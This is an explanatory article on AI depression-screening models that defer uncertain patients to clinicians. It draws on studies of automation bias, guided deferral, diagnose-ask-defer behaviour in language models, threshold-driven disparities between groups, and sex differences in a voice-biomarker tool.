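The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommended in 2023 that clinicians screen adults for depression. The cutoff study is more cautious, and says that clinical trials have not yet established that screening benefits patients. It also advises clinics to favour sensitivity or specificity according to their own health priorities and resources. The cost rule requires a clinic to express that judgment in numbers.

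## What happens to the patients the model declines to classify?

The cost rule gives every deferral the same penalty, but the right penalty depends on what happens to the patient next. In the invented general practice, the model flags 8 of the 100 depressed patients at a confidence threshold of 0.55, wrongly clears 20 and defers 72, along with 218 people who are not depressed. If clinicians interview everyone deferred and recognise 80% of the depression, the practice finds about 66 of the 100. If only half of the deferred patients come to an appointment, it finds about 37, and if nobody contacts them, it finds 8. The selective AUC is 0.641 in all three cases.

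The best argument for judging a threshold by the care it leads to is that one with an excellent risk-coverage curve could still leave most depressed patients on a waiting list. A threshold with an unimpressive curve could work well in a clinic where patients are seen quickly.

Researchers rarely measure what happens to the patients a model declines to classify. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, tested deferral on several kinds of text, including essays and social media posts used to detect depression. Their diagram of the system shows uncertain predictions going to medical staff, but their results leave the deferred cases out of the calculation. On a scale where 0 is random deferral and 1 is perfect deferral, ordinary confidence scored 0.53 on the essays and 0.01 on the posts, where it was almost no better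 than deferring patients at random.

In other simulations, researchers collect clinicians' unaided answers in advance and use them in place of the model's answers in deferred cases. This assumes that clinicians who know a model has declined to answer will respond as they would if there were no model.

### A test with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The clinicians therefore decided separately whether to give each patient antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.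 At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

An AI model used each patient's chest X-ray and other clinical data to score each of the three causes from 0 to 100, for a total of 135 predictions. Jabbour and colleagues knew which predictions were wrong and used that to choose 28 to withhold. They included a few correct ones (about 11% of the 28) because no real system would choose perfectly. The other 107 predictions averaged 91% accuracy.

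Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the remaining six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of any withheld prediction. Three of these six patients had at least one prediction from the set of 28. Clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm, before continuing, that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

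The table covers only the treatment decisions that correspond to the 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions misled the clinicians. Withholding them brought false positives back to the level without AI, but clinicians still failed to give 42% of the needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy also remained lower than without AI (55% against 62%), but that difference was not statistically significant. A simulation that reused the clinicians' unaided answers would have predicted 31%, so it would not have shown the increase in missed treatments.

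The claim in the paper's title, that selective prediction increases false negatives, is true only in comparison with using no AI. Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions had almost the same false negative rate (41%) as those who saw the deferral message. A hospital that already displays every prediction would therefore have about as many false negatives if it withheld the wrong ones, and it would avoid many unnecessary treatments.

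The comparison with no AI is also less reliable than the comparison between the two AI groups, because every clinician assessed the three patients without AI first. Tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could have affected the later decisions. But if tiredness had just made clinicians less inclined to treat, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments, and the rate of unneeded treatment did not fall in the deferral group.

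Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the model had found nothing, even though their understanding had been checked. Or the predictions still on display may have drawn their attention to other causes. For example, if pneumonia had a high score and heart failure had none, pneumonia would come to mind more easily.

Experience with AI tools may limit the increase in false negatives. The false negative rate rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral among clinicians who had never used an AI tool in their practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the clinicians who had used AI were also older and more likely to be physicians.

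### Missed treatment in depression screening

A similar effect would be worse in depression screening than these percentages suggest. A false alarm normally leads to a full assessment, which can correct it, but a missed patient goes home without one. *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, a study of a screening chatbot, notes that late identification can worsen symptoms and raise the risk of chronic disability and suicide. It also cites an estimate that only about half of those affected receive minimally adequate treatment.

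Suppose a clinic defers 1,000 patients, 200 of them depressed, and its clinicians make mistakes at the rates Jabbour and colleagues found. The last two columns give the total penalty when each false alarm counts as 1.

| | Missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 320 | 382 | 940 |
| Predictions shown | 82 | 440 | 522 | 1,260 |
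| Predictions withheld | 84 | 328 | 412 | 1,168 |

Withholding the predictions removes 79% of the harm that showing them causes if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, but only 29% if a missed case is ten times as bad.

These rates may not carry over to depression. The clinicians were answering an online survey about emergency treatment, not interviewing a patient about their mood. When the model deferred on one condition, they also usually still saw its predictions for the other two, which could have distracted them. A depression screen makes only one prediction, so the clinician sees none when the model defers. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people likewise saw either the whole AI output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. A clinician might still reason, though, that the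 model would have flagged a seriously depressed patient.

The hospital study also tested selective prediction under overly favorable conditions, because its withholding rule was almost perfect. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. When DepressLLM defers patients at a confidence threshold of 0.5, only 42% of the labels it withholds are wrong, and clinicians would still see half of its errors. These confident wrong labels could mislead them, and they might also misread the deferrals.

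### Passing on the model's reasons

When a system defers a patient, it can still report what the model found. Strong, Men and Noble (2025) call this guided deferral in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. Their language model reads reports of spinal MRI scans and estimates the probability of three kinds of narrowing at each of six levels of the lower spine. It measures confidence by the same formula as DepressLLM. When confidence is low, a person receives the case with the model's prediction, its best argument that the disorder is present, and its best argument that it is absent.

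Strong and colleagues tried this on the 30 least certain of 540 test predictions, with 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in the spine. Each participant answered first and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer.

All 20 participants became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They also responded differently to the guidance depending on whether the model was right, so they were not simply following it.

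In the hospital study, by contrast, seeing the doubtful predictions made clinicians worse. Two differences could explain this. The hospital predictions were nearly all wrong, whereas predictions with a probability near 0.5 should be right about half the time. The spine participants also committed to an answer before they saw the model's, and then read reasons on both sides. A clinic could copy that order by having the clinician interview a deferred patient before opening the model's output.

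The pilot doesn't show that the reasons themselves helped, because no comparison group saw only the prediction or only a prompt to think again. Guidance appeared only after a participant's answer differed from the model's, so it could not correct mistakes they shared.

An MRI report, like the pathology reports at Stanford, usually contains the answer, so a reader can check the model's reasons against it. But if a patient never mentioned her current mood, guidance based on her transcript would be of little use to the clinician.

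### Asking for more information first

Some uncertain cases may need only one more fact. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let language models make a diagnosis, ask for another piece of information, or pass the case to a clinician. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence about each patient. They did not tell the models how much evidence was hidden. A model could ask one question from a list and, after receiving the recorded answer, either diagnose or defer.

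At least two of the three models, versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT, chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. Once all the evidence had been revealed, Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen still requested more information in half the cases. Switching models could therefore sharply change the number of patients a clinic defers, even if its patients stayed the same.

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same cases with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

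| Qwen's result | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The option to ask made Qwen more hesitant without making it more accurate. It gave 29 fewer diagnoses, and the share of its diagnoses that were correct fell from 77% to 72%. Yang and Wu count 14 of the original 32 errors as rescued, but by their figures only one of those became a correct diagnosis and the other 13 became deferrals. In exchange, 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses were lost. (Another 15 correct diagnoses came from cases where Qwen had previously abstained.)

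The overall number of errors also combines two opposite changes. When all the evidence was available, wrong diagnoses fell by seven, probably because Qwen so often asked for information that did not exist and then gave no diagnosis. In the 150 cases with incomplete evidence, where it could learn something by asking, wrong diagnoses rose by five.

Qwen's choice of question hardly mattered either. It made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after an answer to its own question and in 57% after an answer to a random question, and the diagnoses were about equally accurate (65% and 67%). In the 81 cases where the two questions differed, its own question led to a better result in 16 and a worse one in 16.

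The patients were synthetic, and a model that could ask several questions in its own words might do better. Yang and Wu also had no standard for when deferral was the right choice. Still, the result suggests that a model that recognises missing information may not be able to make good use of it.

DepressLLM predicts a patient's score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that doesn't require a clinician. A clinic could therefore give the PHQ-9 itself to patients whose predictions are uncertain. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, however, nearly nine in ten patients would have to fill it in, so the clinic might as well give it to everyone.

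### How a threshold can widen gaps between groups

Even if every deferred patient gets good care, a confidence threshold may help some groups more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases, but accuracy in the group that started lowest rose less than in the others or fell. In a task about the logical relation between two sentences, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a task about hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell.

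To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin. The margin equals the confidence if the label is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. At a confidence threshold t, the model mislabels everyone with a margin of −t or less, defers everyone between −t and t, and correctly labels the rest. If F(t) is the share of a group with a margin of t or less, the group's accuracy at that threshold is

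Accuracy = (1 − F(t)) / (F(−t) + 1 − F(t))

The invented groups below have bell-shaped margins with a standard deviation of 1. As in the paper, confidence is half the log-odds of the chosen label, so a threshold of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 for that label.

| Group's average margin | Accuracy for everyone | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
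| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The threshold cuts the error rate from 16% to 4% in the top group, but only from 40% to 32% in the middle group, because the model makes many of the middle group's errors with enough confidence to pass the threshold. In the bottom group, confident labels are wrong more often than uncertain ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below.

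In their X-ray example, a model had to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid, and it then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need detection because they may not have been treated yet. A similar problem could arise in depression screening. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, DepressLLM identified mentions of having no diagnosis as important, so an undiagnosed person with depression could receive a confident "not depressed", and a higher threshold might not catch the mistake.

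Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to minimise the error of the worst-performing group. Accuracy then improved in every group as coverage fell, although small gaps remained on two datasets, including the X-rays. The method requires developers to know which group each training case belongs to. For depression, that could mean recording age, sex and whether the patient already had a diagnosis.

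These five datasets are a hard test because the researchers chose them for their misleading shortcuts and defined the groups by those shortcuts. Differences between ordinary demographic groups might be smaller. But *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that, in income prediction with deferral based on uncertainty, the false negative rate differed by 0.4 between white men and Black women.

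A model can also defer some groups of patients more often than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that deferral can widen disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. In a depression clinic, deferred patients would be better off than the others if they saw a clinician within days, but worse off if they waited for months.

### Men and women in a depression screen that defers

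The clearest evidence about depression comes from a tool that analyses the sound of a voice rather than the words. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and recorded them answering "How was your day?" in English. The tool, made by Kintsugi, gives a score from 0 to 1 and recommends further evaluation when the score is between 0.4449 and 0.5631. It deferred 920 of 4,456 people (about 21%) in this way. Among the others, sensitivity was 71% and specificity 74% at a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10.

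A supplement, *Mazur Supplemental Materials*, describes the deferred people, and from it one can calculate the deferral rate for each sex.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 21% | 20% |
| Sensitivity among the rest | 74% | 59% |
| Specificity among the rest | 69% | 84% |

The tool deferred men and women about equally often, but among those it classified, it missed 41% of the depressed men and 26% of the depressed women. The French speech study had suggested that abstention could make up for uneven performance between groups. Abstention did not do so here because the tool's confidence was no lower for men than for women.

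The tool's lower sensitivity and higher specificity for men suggest that it gives them lower scores overall. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it may associate a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression, which is less common among men. A fixed deferral band can't correct this shift, because many depressed men would score below the band instead of inside it. The tool showed the same pattern in people aged 60 or over, with 63% sensitivity and 87% specificity, compared with 72% for both in younger people.

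*Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) found a similar difference between the sexes with a model that classified every patient. The model's specificity was 91% for elderly men and 62% for elderly women, and 43 of its 48 false positives were women.

The people the Kintsugi tool deferred had an average PHQ-9 score of 9.7, the same as for the whole group, and their scores were spread almost as widely. Many must have scored far from the cutoff, so a clinician who assumed that a deferred patient was only mildly depressed would often be wrong.

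Comparable figures for language models are hard to find. Moon and colleagues list the age and sex of the people whose memories they collected, but they report threshold results only for all 740 test participants together. A breakdown by age matters for DepressLLM because *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) found that a model based on people's words became less accurate as speakers got older. *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (2025) compares "coverage" by age and sex, but uses the word to mean how often a predicted range contains a person's true score, not how many people get an answer. No depression study seems to have reported how many people get an answer in each language.

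### The lack of trials

There appears to be no published trial or clinical deployment in which researchers followed patients whom a language model had screened for depression but declined to classify. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of these screening models, concludes that they are about as accurate as the PHQ-9 but that their performance in real-world settings needs more study.

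Researchers could randomly assign clinics to use the PHQ-9 alone, a model that labels everyone, or a model that defers uncertain cases. They would need to record how many deferred patients got an appointment, how long they waited, how many the clinicians assessed correctly, and how many began treatment. They would also need to interview some of the patients whom the model had confidently cleared, to find the cases it missed.

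The Kintsugi voice tool came closest to this kind of use. In a presentation published by the US Food and Drug Administration, Kintsugi reported that a behavioural-health platform had used the tool to improve early detection and measured a 19-fold return on investment. The company's case study gives no figures for patients' health and doesn't mention deferral. Kintsugi has since announced it is closing its commercial operations and releasing its core work as open source.
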